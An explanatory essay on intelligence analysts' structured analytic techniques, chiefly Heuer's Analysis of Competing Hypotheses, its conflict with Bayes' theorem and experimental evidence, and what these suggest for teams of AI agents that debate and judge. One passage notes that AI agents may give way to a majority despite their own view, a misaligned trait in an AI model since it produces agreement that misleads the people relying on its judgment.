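# What structured analytic methods teach about multi-agent AI deliberation

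## What are structured analytic methods, and what is a team of AI agents?

Structured analytic techniques (SATs) are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make an intelligence analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. An analyst can use some of them alone, for instance by listing the assumptions beneath a conclusion and testing each one. Other techniques assign roles to members of a group. A devil's advocate, for example, has to argue against the group's leading view, regardless of personal belief. US intelligence agencies have taught such methods for decades. More recently, builders of AI systems have begun assigning similar roles to agents, which are language models running with their own instructions and context, often with tools such as a search engine. For example, one agent drafts an answer, another attacks it, and a third decides. Whether experience with human analysts is a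 useful guide to teams of AI agents depends on what each arrangement consists of and how we could tell whether it worked.

### Why agencies wanted written procedures

Intelligence analysts work from material other people collect, such as satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and newspapers. They tell officials what the agency knows, what it doesn't know and what to expect. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) describes the job as forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights. The evidence is incomplete, some of it is deceptive, and there is far too much of it. The WMD Commission examined US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction after the invasion of Iraq. *Analysis*, a chapter of its 2005 report, cites a 1994 study which found that analysts had to scan 200 to 300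 documents in two hours each day just to find the ones worth writing about. The chapter also describes an Iraq analyst so pressed for daily items that he stopped reading his own in-box and left it to a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons.

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, studied what people do with evidence like this. He had worked on the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom some in the CIA believed was a plant, and concluded that his colleagues had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for the suspicious events around him. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote a series of internal articles that turned findings from cognitive psychology into advice for analysts. The CIA later published them as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). One error that worried him was confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a view one already holds or to weigh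 evidence in its favour. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote in the foreword that expertise gives no protection against such errors and can make them worse, because experts and their readers trust the mistaken judgment more. Heuer wanted analysts to examine how they reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. His best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

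Jack Davis, another CIA veteran, recounts in the introduction to Heuer's book that MacEachin spent his weekends in the mid-1990s reading papers his directorate had already published. MacEachin found that about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument behind their judgments, and another third had a flawed one. He set up a course on analytic standards, which nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers attended in 1996 and 1997.

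In October 2002, about a year after the September 11 attacks, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on Iraq's weapons. Analysts had presumed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and read ambiguous evidence as proof of it. The agencies had formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions but did not use them. Training had evidently not been enough, though nobody can say what the estimate would have looked like without it.

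Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The Act required the new Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out "alternative analysis", which it equates with red-team analysis (in which a separate group challenges an analysis or reasons from an adversary's side). It also required regular reviews of finished reports to check whether they described their sources properly, expressed uncertainty and separated evidence from assumption. Red-team analysis is the only technique that either provision names, although some accounts say the Act made SATs compulsory. A few months later, the WMD Commission complained in *Analysis* that analysts struggled to state their assumptions and explain their logic, and it urged agencies to make alternative hypotheses a normal part of the work.

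SATs were a ready-made way to meet these demands, and training in them spread. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), set out the basic techniques on which the agency had built its foundation courses. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research institute RAND, reports that the DIA was by then training every new analyst in four techniques. Marine Corps Intelligence, working with RAND, had developed a set of 28.

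### The three families

The US government's own guide, the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, sorts the techniques into three families in its March 2009 edition.

Diagnostic techniques, such as ACH and the key assumptions check, aim to bring assumptions and arguments into the open. A CIA paper that Artner and colleagues reviewed shows how the key assumptions check works. The paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, it weighed the evidence for and against, noted what was unknown, and worked out what would follow if the assumption were false. It also considered whether the assumption might once have been true but no longer was.

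Contrarian techniques challenge the current view. They include devil's advocacy and the "what if" exercise, in which analysts suppose that an unwelcome event has happened and work out how it could have come about, without estimating its likelihood. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups each build the best case for a rival hypothesis. Artner and colleagues reviewed a CIA paper of this type and thought it useful mainly as an internal exercise. The paper gave no specific signs that would show which outcome was becoming more likely, and it did not explain what each would mean for the United States. Readers also could not tell whether the analysts disagreed or had merely taken sides for the exercise, and an official would weigh a real disagreement among experts differently.

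Imaginative techniques are meant to produce new ideas. Brainstorming is the simplest. Analysts may also describe several alternative futures for a country, or form a red team to plan as the adversary would.

### RAND's review of the evidence

Hardly anyone had tried to find out whether SATs improved analysis. In 2014 Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists, and found no agency that routinely measured how often its people used SATs or what difference the techniques made. Heuer himself had said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the charter or the resources to test them. The case for SATs rested largely on what he and his co-author Randolph Pherson called face validity, meaning that a technique looks sound if it is designed to counter a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to do so.

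The few existing studies were old, and their results were mixed. In two experiments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in 2005, writing out scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson objected that agencies write scenarios to prepare officials for several possible futures, not to make predictions. That is a fair reply, but preparedness is harder to measure than accuracy.

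Artner and colleagues then ran a pilot review of their own. Their three samples came to 63 intelligence products, of which 18 showed signs of a SAT:

| Sample | Products | Showing a SAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| DIA and CIA documents on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used SATs considered a broader range of outcomes. Those that didn't tended to assume that current trends would continue, although the reviewers thought many of these were incisive and some were outstanding.

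This is weak evidence, and the reviewers offered it only to illustrate what a larger study could do. The most common technique in the sample was alternative scenarios, and a paper built on alternative scenarios will almost inevitably discuss more outcomes. The analysts also did not use SATs at random and may have reserved them for subjects that suited the techniques. Most importantly, the review did not examine accuracy. Every paper that used a SAT dealt mainly with what intelligence professionals call mysteries, meaning future events that depend on choices not yet made. None used one on a puzzle, a question of present or past fact that enough evidence would settle, although answers to puzzles are the easiest to check. Stebbins and colleagues (2026) still treat the techniques as established tradecraft that newer forecasting methods should complement.

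### The parts of an agent team

A language model bases its answer on its context, which is the text it has been given, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. Each agent in a team has a separate context, so one agent has access to what another has read only if a message includes it. The builder gives each agent a role, usually just a paragraph of instructions such as "find the weakest assumption in this draft". A program then passes messages between the agents, often in rounds. In multi-agent debate, the most familiar arrangement, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own one or more times.

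A team needs a way to turn these messages into a single answer. An agent acting as judge may read the exchange and decide, or the team may use a vote or an average. If the agents never discussed the question, combining their answers by vote or average is aggregation rather than debate. In decomposition, a coordinator splits the problem into parts, hands them out and assembles the results. One model often plays every role.

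Take a short question. Country A has moved two armoured brigades to its border with Country B. Will it invade within 30 days?

| Step | Human cell | Agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The team leader writes down three explanations: an invasion, an exercise, a bluff to win concessions | A coordinator agent writes down the same three |
| Evidence | An imagery specialist counts fuel trucks while a political analyst reads speeches | One agent gets the imagery reports in its context and another gets the speeches |
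| Challenge | The leader appoints a colleague to argue against the favourite explanation | A further agent runs with instructions to do the same |
| Revision | The cell meets, argues and redrafts over some days | The program shows each agent the others' answers, for two rounds |
| Answer | The leader settles on 20 percent for an invasion, and a senior reviewer approves the paper or sends it back | A judge agent reads the last round and gives 20 percent |

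### How to score a judgment

Forecasts are hard to score unless they give numerical probabilities, and analysts have often preferred to describe likelihood in words. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials in charge of such estimates, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1 to 4 (20 percent) to 4 to 1 (80 percent).

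Numerical judgments can be measured in several ways. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly or, more loosely, how close the judgments come to the truth. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20 percent will occur. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If three in ten border crises end in invasion, a forecaster who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which crises are more likely to end in invasion.

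The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over many questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A 20 percent forecast of an invasion scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if no invasion happens and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles these figures for a yes-or-no question.) Artner and colleagues warn that a careless accuracy study rewards easy predictions, so anyone comparing two methods' scores has to test both on the same questions.

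Estimates are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. Coherent estimates can still be wrong, but coherence can be checked without waiting 30 days for the outcome. Suppose the cell gives 20 percent to an invasion, 60 percent to an exercise and 40 percent to a bluff, with no overlap between the three. The total is 120 percent, so at least one number is wrong whatever the brigades do.

None of these measures can settle whether Country B's allies should evacuate their embassies at a 20 percent risk. That depends partly on how to weigh the staff's safety against the panic an evacuation might start. This is a value-laden judgment, and the outcome alone cannot show that the weighting was right.

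### The equal-budget comparison

An agent team does far more computing than a single model that answers once. If a question takes up 200 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and each answer takes 500, a single model answering once processes 700 tokens. If three agents instead answer the question, read all three answers, revise once and pass the results to a judge, the team writes seven answers, including the judge's. Counting what the agents and the judge read, it processes 10,900 tokens, more than fifteen times as many as the single model.

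If the team then does better, the discussion may not be the reason. A single model also tends to improve when it can reason at greater length, or answer seven times and take the majority. A fair test therefore compares the agent team with one good model that has the same computing budget, used in whatever way works best. The single model has to be good because a team of weak models that beats one weak model is of little interest if a stronger model would do better alone for the same money. Human studies face the same problem, since five analysts who work on a question for a week ought to beat one who has an afternoon.

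### Where analysts and agents differ

The WMD Commission argued in *Analysis* that keeping the 15 US intelligence organisations separate was valuable because separate units encourage diverse viewpoints and develop different specialities. The agents in an AI team, by contrast, may all be copies of one model. Three such agents share the same training and are liable to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people with different backgrounds. Mixing models from different companies probably helps, though those models have learned from much of the same text. The difference between agents and human analysts is one of degree, since analysts in separate agencies can also share a false assumption, as they did about Iraq.

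An agent also has no career at stake. When Robert Gates ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s, he read nearly every major paper before publication and sent many back. Davis writes in his introduction to Heuer's book that analysts and managers raised their standards to avoid the pain of rejection. Ambition can also discourage candour. The WMD Commission feared that an office devoted solely to dissent would lose credibility and that analysts would not want to work there. An agent has no promotion to lose by disagreeing and no reputation to protect by checking its sources twice. If it still gives way to a majority, the cause must be its training or its instructions.

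Finally, agents tend to follow role instructions closely. A person appointed as devil's advocate may argue halfheartedly or hold back to spare a colleague. An agent given the same role will usually produce objections however often it is asked, even when the view it is attacking is right. The judge then has to work out which objections have merit.

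## How does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reach its answer?

Heuer developed ACH for analyzing deception, but he wanted it to prevent a common mistake. An analyst picks the explanation that seems most likely, checks whether the evidence fits it, and stops when it does. In his book, Heuer calls this satisficing, a term from decision research for taking the first solution that seems good enough. Much of the same evidence may fit other explanations equally well, but the analyst never finds out. In ACH, the analyst lists all the explanations side by side on paper, because few people can keep several in mind while working out how each piece of evidence bears on every one.

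### The eight steps

In step 1, the analyst lists the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility and the method cannot select an explanation that nobody listed. In the earlier example of Country A's brigades on the border, the hypotheses are an invasion, an exercise and a bluff. Heuer sets no correct number of hypotheses, though he thinks more than seven may be unmanageable. He also warns against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet. A competent deceiver leaves little evidence of deception, so a lack of such evidence early on proves very little.

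In step 2, the analyst lists evidence and arguments. Heuer wants this list to include the analyst's own assumptions about the other country's goals and habits, because these often drive the conclusion. He also wants it to include things that should have happened if a hypothesis were true but haven't. For example, a necessary preparation that an army hasn't made can matter more than the preparations anyone has seen.

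In step 3, the analyst draws up a matrix and works across it one row at a time, marking each item as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Invasion | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two armoured brigades have moved to the border | C | C | C |
| Field hospitals with stocks of blood have followed | C | I | I |
| Country A has not called up its reservists | I | C | C |
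| The brigades have fuel for only a few days | I | C | C |
| Country A gave its neighbours no notice of an exercise | C | I | C |
| Inconsistent marks | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In step 4, the analyst takes out the row about the brigades, because it fits all three hypotheses, and keeps it in a separate list. The analyst can also reword hypotheses, add one, or merge two that no evidence can distinguish.

The analyst waits until step 5 to read down the columns and compare the hypotheses. Heuer's rule is that the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent marks is probably the most likely. In this example, that is the bluff. He calls this ranking rough because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and the marks don't show how much each piece matters.

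In step 6, the analyst tests what the answer depends on. If the report about the reservists is wrong, the invasion hypothesis has one mark against it, the same number as the bluff. So the analyst should go back and ask how anyone knows there has been no call-up, and whether Country A could hide one.

In step 7 the analyst reports the likelihood of all three hypotheses. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from 55 to 85 percent, and officials may need a plan in case the hypothesis is false. In step 8 the analyst lists future events that would change the judgment, such as a call-up or the clearing of minefields. Writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain them away if they happen.

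### Why the count goes against hypotheses

The method rests on two ideas. The first is that evidence has to be diagnostic, meaning more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but gives little help in deciding which illness it is. Analysts who fill in a matrix often discover that most of the support for their favourite explanation is undiagnostic, and that their judgment depends on a few items.

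The other idea is that refuting a hypothesis is safer than confirming one. Anyone can find many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, but they never prove it, because they may also be consistent with a rival. One solid fact that contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. If photographs showed that the tanks on the border had no engines, analysts could reject the invasion hypothesis despite any number of belligerent speeches.

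Heuer illustrates ACH with India's 1998 nuclear tests. US agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. He argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have included the hypothesis that India was planning a test and concealing the preparations. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence of a test if India was hiding it. His argument is plausible, but he chose the hypotheses after the tests had taken place.

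### The same evidence under Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. For two hypotheses it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the item under H1 ÷ probability of the item under H2), with one such ratio for each item

Suppose the only possibilities are an exercise (H1) and an invasion (H2). Country A holds exercises on this border most years, so before looking at the evidence, the analyst assigns prior probabilities of 0.9 to the exercise and 0.1 to the invasion. Three items of evidence then come in. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the items are independent of one another once we know which hypothesis is true.

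| | Exercise (H1) | Invasion (H2) | Ratio, H1 to H2 | ACH marks, H1 / H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | none |
| No notice of an exercise | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2/3 | I / C |
| Soldiers' leave cancelled | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2/3 | I / C |
| Television crews filming the tanks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | C / C |

ACH favours the invasion, which has no inconsistent marks, over the exercise, which has two. But the exercise is more likely. Bayes' theorem gives it odds of 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86 percent.

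The priors explain most of this gap. If both hypotheses had started at 0.5, the three items would have given odds of 3 to 2 for the invasion, and the two methods would have ranked the hypotheses in the same order. The count leaves out the fact that exercises are common and invasions rare. An analyst could add it as a row of evidence, but it would then count for only one mark, the same as the cancelled leave. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, warn that ACH will diverge from Bayes' theorem when the priors are far from equal.

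ACH also discards support for a hypothesis, which can change the answer. The presence of television crews multiplies the odds of an exercise by 1.5, which exactly cancels one of the items against it, but ACH counts only the item against. Since the crews are consistent with both hypotheses, step 4 may even remove them from the matrix. Three such items would make the exercise the likelier hypothesis even from equal priors, but ACH would still count two items against it and none against the other hypothesis.

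Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give a starker example, using a version of ACH with marks from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A has four marks of 2 and one of −2. Hypothesis B has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. Only the negative marks are added up, so B wins with −1 to A's −2, although hardly anything supports it. They suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a universal claim such as "all swans are white" can be refuted by one black swan but never proved. Intelligence questions are mostly about particular events, and a single report seldom rules one out. In the worked example, four exercises in ten take place without notice, so the missing notice is far from enough to rule out an exercise.

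The marks also don't show how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The cancelled leave has a probability of 0.6 under the invasion hypothesis and 0.4 under the exercise hypothesis, so it favours invasion by 3 to 2 and gets an I under exercise. An item with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01 would favour invasion by 60 to 1 but get the same I. A careful analyst might not call something inconsistent when it happens 40 percent of the time, but then neither hypothesis would have a mark against it and ACH could not rank them. Heuer gives no threshold for inconsistency. Mandel and colleagues complain that an analyst could take "consistent" to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely now that the evidence is in, or just that the two seem to go together.

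Finally, the count depends on how the analyst divides the evidence into rows. In the border matrix, suppose a colleague lists the field hospitals and the blood stocks separately, and combines the reservists and the fuel into one row about missing preparations for a long war. The facts are the same, but the invasion now has one mark against it, the bluff two and the exercise three, so the favoured hypothesis changes from a bluff to an invasion. Similarly, if two newspapers copy one agency report, an analyst who lists both adds a mark without learning anything. Bayes' theorem handles these cases correctly, because two halves of a fact have the same joint probability as the whole and an exact copy adds nothing to the original. But the analyst must still notice the connection and not multiply the ratios as if the items were independent.

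The philosopher Nicholaos Jones (2018), in *Critical Epistemology for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, treats this kind of instability as the method's main weakness. Two analysts can share the same evidence, agree on how diagnostic it is, and still rank the hypotheses differently. But Jones credits ACH with needing far less calculation than Bayesian methods, and with relying less on subjective judgment than choosing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence.

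Niemoczynski (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*. The worry, which he discusses under the name "psychologism", is that Heuer starts from how people think and says too little about what justifies a conclusion. He argues for abductive reasoning, in which an analyst works back from the evidence to an explanation that would account for it. The comparison with Bayes supports at least part of the objection. People give too much weight to evidence for their own views, but that doesn't justify giving it zero weight.

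However, the hypothesis with the fewest I's is also the most probable one by Bayes' theorem if the hypotheses start out equally likely, the items of evidence are independent, and every C stands for one fixed probability and every I for another, lower one. The closer a real problem comes to these conditions, the more reliable the count is.

### The defenders' reply

Heuer presents the matrix as an aid to thinking, not a way to compute probabilities, and writes that the analyst has to make the decision. The matrix is meant to make people spend time on explanations they would otherwise have neglected, and he reports that they often come away less sure of what they thought they knew. It also leaves a record, so two analysts who disagree about the border can find the row where their marks differ and argue about that.

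On this view, the worked example is irrelevant, because an analyst who knew that exercises were nine times as likely as invasions would notice that the count ignored this and overrule it. Heuer explicitly allows for such disagreement. He says it shows that the analyst has left an important factor out of the matrix and should go back and add it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the marks are meant as exact arithmetic. It defends the whole method less well, because Heuer also makes claims about accuracy. He says that the procedure increases the odds of getting the right answer, and that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the likeliest. Confirmation bias can also return if an analyst may keep adding rows until the matrix agrees with a judgment already made, though the added rows are at least on paper, where a colleague can challenge them.

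Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe a more relaxed view within the intelligence community that techniques like ACH may be imperfect but almost certainly do no harm and probably do some good. Whether they are harmless would need to be tested in experiments with analysts, but a ranking that discards half the evidence could mislead someone who trusted it.

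### Weighted versions

The simplest repair is to give some marks more weight than others. A team at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) worked with Heuer on software for this purpose, which *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) describes as an experimental program. Karvetski and Mandel explain that an analyst using the PARC tool rates the credibility and relevance of each item as high, medium or low, and picks a grade of consistency for each cell. The program turns the ratings into numbers and calculates an inconsistency score for each hypothesis.

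A rumour therefore no longer has to count as much as a photograph. In the border matrix, an analyst who thought the blood stocks were very inconsistent with a bluff could double the weight of that mark, and the bluff would no longer score better than the invasion. But the score still counts only inconsistencies, so supporting evidence adds nothing. It also includes no prior, and splitting a row can still change the result. The weights are a convention, and nobody has measured whether "very inconsistent" evidence is twice or fifty times as strong as "inconsistent" evidence.

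Heuer mentions a better option, which is to replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem uses these probabilities, so adding a prior for each hypothesis turns the matrix into a Bayesian calculation.

### Base rates and subjective logic

Two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the US government, developed a variant of the method for detecting deception. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, retell their main example, in which inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Pope and Jøsang treat krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment (it actually comes from nuclear fission and escapes mainly when plants reprocess spent reactor fuel), so an analyst may conclude that the country has a nuclear programme. But oil companies also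 use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. The variant makes the analyst ask how often the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false, and how common such programmes are.

Suppose the prior probability of an enrichment programme is 10 percent, and the chance of detecting krypton is 90 percent if there is one. If krypton would be detected in only 1 percent of countries without a programme, finding it raises the probability of a programme to about 91 percent. If it would be detected in half of them, the probability rises only to about 17 percent. An ACH matrix could have the same C under "enrichment programme" in both cases.

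Pope and Jøsang's version replaces steps 3 to 6 with a formal calculation. The analyst judges how likely each hypothesis is if an item of evidence is true and if it is false, or how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The choice depends on which one influences the other. In the krypton example, the gas is assumed to result from the programme, so it is natural to ask how likely the gas would be with and without a programme. President Kennedy probably meant his public warning in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba to influence the Soviet decision, so it is better to ask how likely the Soviets would be to send missiles after hearing it. An analyst who instead asks how likely such a warning would be if missiles were on their way might take it as a sign of missiles.

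The method also separates probability from ignorance. Each opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate (the probability to assume in the absence of evidence):

expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

With a belief of 0.7, disbelief of 0.1, uncertainty of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.8. These values correspond to seven favourable cases and one unfavourable one. After hundreds of cases the probability might still be 0.8, but the uncertainty would be close to zero, and an official could see the difference. Software does the calculations and works out how diagnostic each item of evidence is from the analyst's other judgments.

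The advice on base rates brings back part of the original problem. For events that can happen only once, Pope and Jøsang strongly discourage anything but equal base rates, such as one third each for three hypotheses. Analysts should enter any reason to think otherwise as evidence, where others can inspect it and nobody can count it twice. This is sensible, but an analyst who forgets to enter the history of exercises on the border will again start from equal odds. The starting point also depends on how the analyst words the hypotheses. If the analyst divides "invasion" into a full invasion and a limited incursion, there are now four hypotheses at one quarter each, so the combined base rate of an invasion rises from a third to a half before anyone has looked at the evidence.

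*An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* describes a related model that also allows for uncertainty about how much weight an item of evidence deserves, and automates some of the process.

### Bayesian networks

*Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) shows how to turn an ACH matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to their effects, with a table of probabilities for each. Its fictitious example, which asks whether terrorists will attack oil facilities around Abadan in Iran, also illustrates what can go wrong with marks. Judged by the number of minuses, a pipeline bombing is the most likely outcome, with two, and no attack is the least likely, with a minus for all seven items. One of the seven concerns the capacity of the Abadan refinery, which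 would be the same whether or not anyone planned to bomb it.

In the network every hypothesis must have a prior, so the analyst has to consider how often threats of this kind come to nothing. The analyst also decides how strong each item of evidence is. Valtorta and colleagues give one item a probability of 0.7 if a pipeline attack is under way and 0.01 if it isn't. That item multiplies the odds of an attack by 70 in the network, but in the matrix it is only a plus, which doesn't affect the result.

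A direct translation of the matrix, with arrows only from hypotheses to evidence, still can't show that two reports share a source or that one hypothesis makes another more likely. Valtorta and colleagues therefore add nodes in between, such as a general threat level that affects several items at once. They consider this especially important for rumours and deception, where one false story may reach the analyst by several routes.

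This takes more work than filling in a matrix. The suggested conversion gives an item the same starting probability whether it was marked plus or minus, so the analyst has to supply the real figures from databases or judgment. Five mutually exclusive hypotheses and seven items require 35 probabilities as well as the priors, and more if the items depend on one another. For an event with no close precedent, many of these numbers will be guesses.

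*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) offers a structured procedure for building such networks as a group. Members may disagree about the numbers, but they can see what depends on them. In the worked example, a colleague who thinks the prior for an exercise should be 0.5 instead of 0.9 can change it and see the odds shift from 6:1 for an exercise to 3:2 for an invasion.

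## Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses improve analysts' judgments?

In most experiments, people who used ACH judged no better than people who didn't, and in some they judged slightly worse. Heuer had called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his book's chapter on it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Most later experiments found no such advantage. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six of them and concludes that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help.

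### A captive from one of four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran the main test with working analysts, studying fifty from a British intelligence organisation during a training course. Most were new to the job, and their average experience was 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned half to take the organisation's half-day ACH class and then apply all eight steps to a test problem. The other half worked on the problem before taking the class and could use any approach they liked.

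The problem concerned a man captured in a fictitious region with four tribes. The analysts learned each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, 90 percent of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10 percent of the Acanda. They also learned which of these characteristics the captive had, and the researchers told them to treat all this information as accurate. Each analyst then gave the probability that the captive belonged to each tribe.

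Bayes' theorem gives a correct answer to this problem if the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe. The third column below shows what the answer would have been if the tribes had been equally large.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability with equal-sized tribes | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
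| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The captive is most likely a Conda, but only because the Acanda are so rare. An analyst who interpreted all 12 characteristics correctly but forgot the population shares would have chosen Acanda. The problem therefore tests a known weakness of ACH, which is that its matrix has no place for prior probabilities.

Both groups did poorly. The ACH group's probabilities differed from the correct ones by 26 percentage points on average, and the untrained group's by 21. Random numbers would have differed by 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the untrained group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence that ACH does harm. They are better evidence against a benefit, because the 95 percent confidence interval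 for the difference in error runs from about 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it.

ACH is meant mainly to rank hypotheses, so Mandel and colleagues also checked how analysts ranked the tribes. The two groups did about equally badly. In the ACH group, 9 of the 25 analysts correctly named Conda as the most likely tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

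ACH did help analysts recognise useful evidence. The researchers asked everyone to rate how useful each characteristic was, and compared the ratings with a statistical measure of how much each characteristic improves the chance of naming the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the untrained group, a large and statistically significant difference. However, the ACH analysts with the best ratings were hardly more accurate than the others in their group, whereas untrained analysts with better ratings made smaller errors. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows of the matrix draws attention to the evidence, but that ACH then gives analysts a poor rule for combining it. They had not predicted the result and describe this explanation as speculative.

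### Which steps the analysts followed

Dhami and colleagues examined the written work of the same 50 analysts to see how they had reached their answers. Some totals in the table are below 25 because several untrained analysts wrote too little to classify.

| What the analyst did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
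| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Scored all the evidence by a consistent rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched the working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The ACH group was more thorough in several ways that Heuer would have wanted. But only three of its members used the population shares, compared with about half of the untrained group. This is the clearest sign of harm in the experiment, because the shares determine which tribe ranks first. Analysts who might have thought of the shares on their own apparently left them out when the procedure didn't require them.

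Only five of the trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule and counted only the evidence against each tribe. Most of the others weighed evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did. So the experiment shows what happens when an organisation teaches ACH and tells people to use it, which is what an agency needs to know when deciding whether to pay for the training. It is not quite a test of ACH followed exactly. These analysts had just taken the class and had the steps in front of them, and real users are unlikely to follow the steps more closely. Dhami and colleagues mention a 2007 report in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

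Following ACH more strictly might not have helped. If an analyst marks an item as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of the tribe's members resemble the captive in that respect, Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five marks each, and Dengo, the second most likely tribe, comes last with seven. Conda does come first if the analyst also doubles the marks for resemblances of 10 percent or less and removes the two items that count against every tribe. ACH allows both choices but leaves the thresholds to the analyst. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 ACH analysts had at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four.

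The untrained analysts were also asked to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which covers a good part of ACH. Sixteen of them drew a matrix without being prompted. The study therefore did not simply compare ACH with intuition, and a group with no guidance might have done worse.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the answers by arithmetic after the analysts had handed them in. They began by recalibrating each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. Take an analyst who gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, a total of 120. The procedure looks for the set of probabilities that adds up to 100 and lies closest to the original one, as measured by the squared changes. In this case it takes 5 points off each number, which gives 15, 25, 35 and 25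 percent. (No probability may fall below zero, so if one would, it stays at zero and the others absorb the rest.)

This correction cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH group most, because much of that group's error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100. After the correction, the two groups were almost equally accurate. An even simpler correction, dividing each probability by the analyst's total, cut the error to 13 points.

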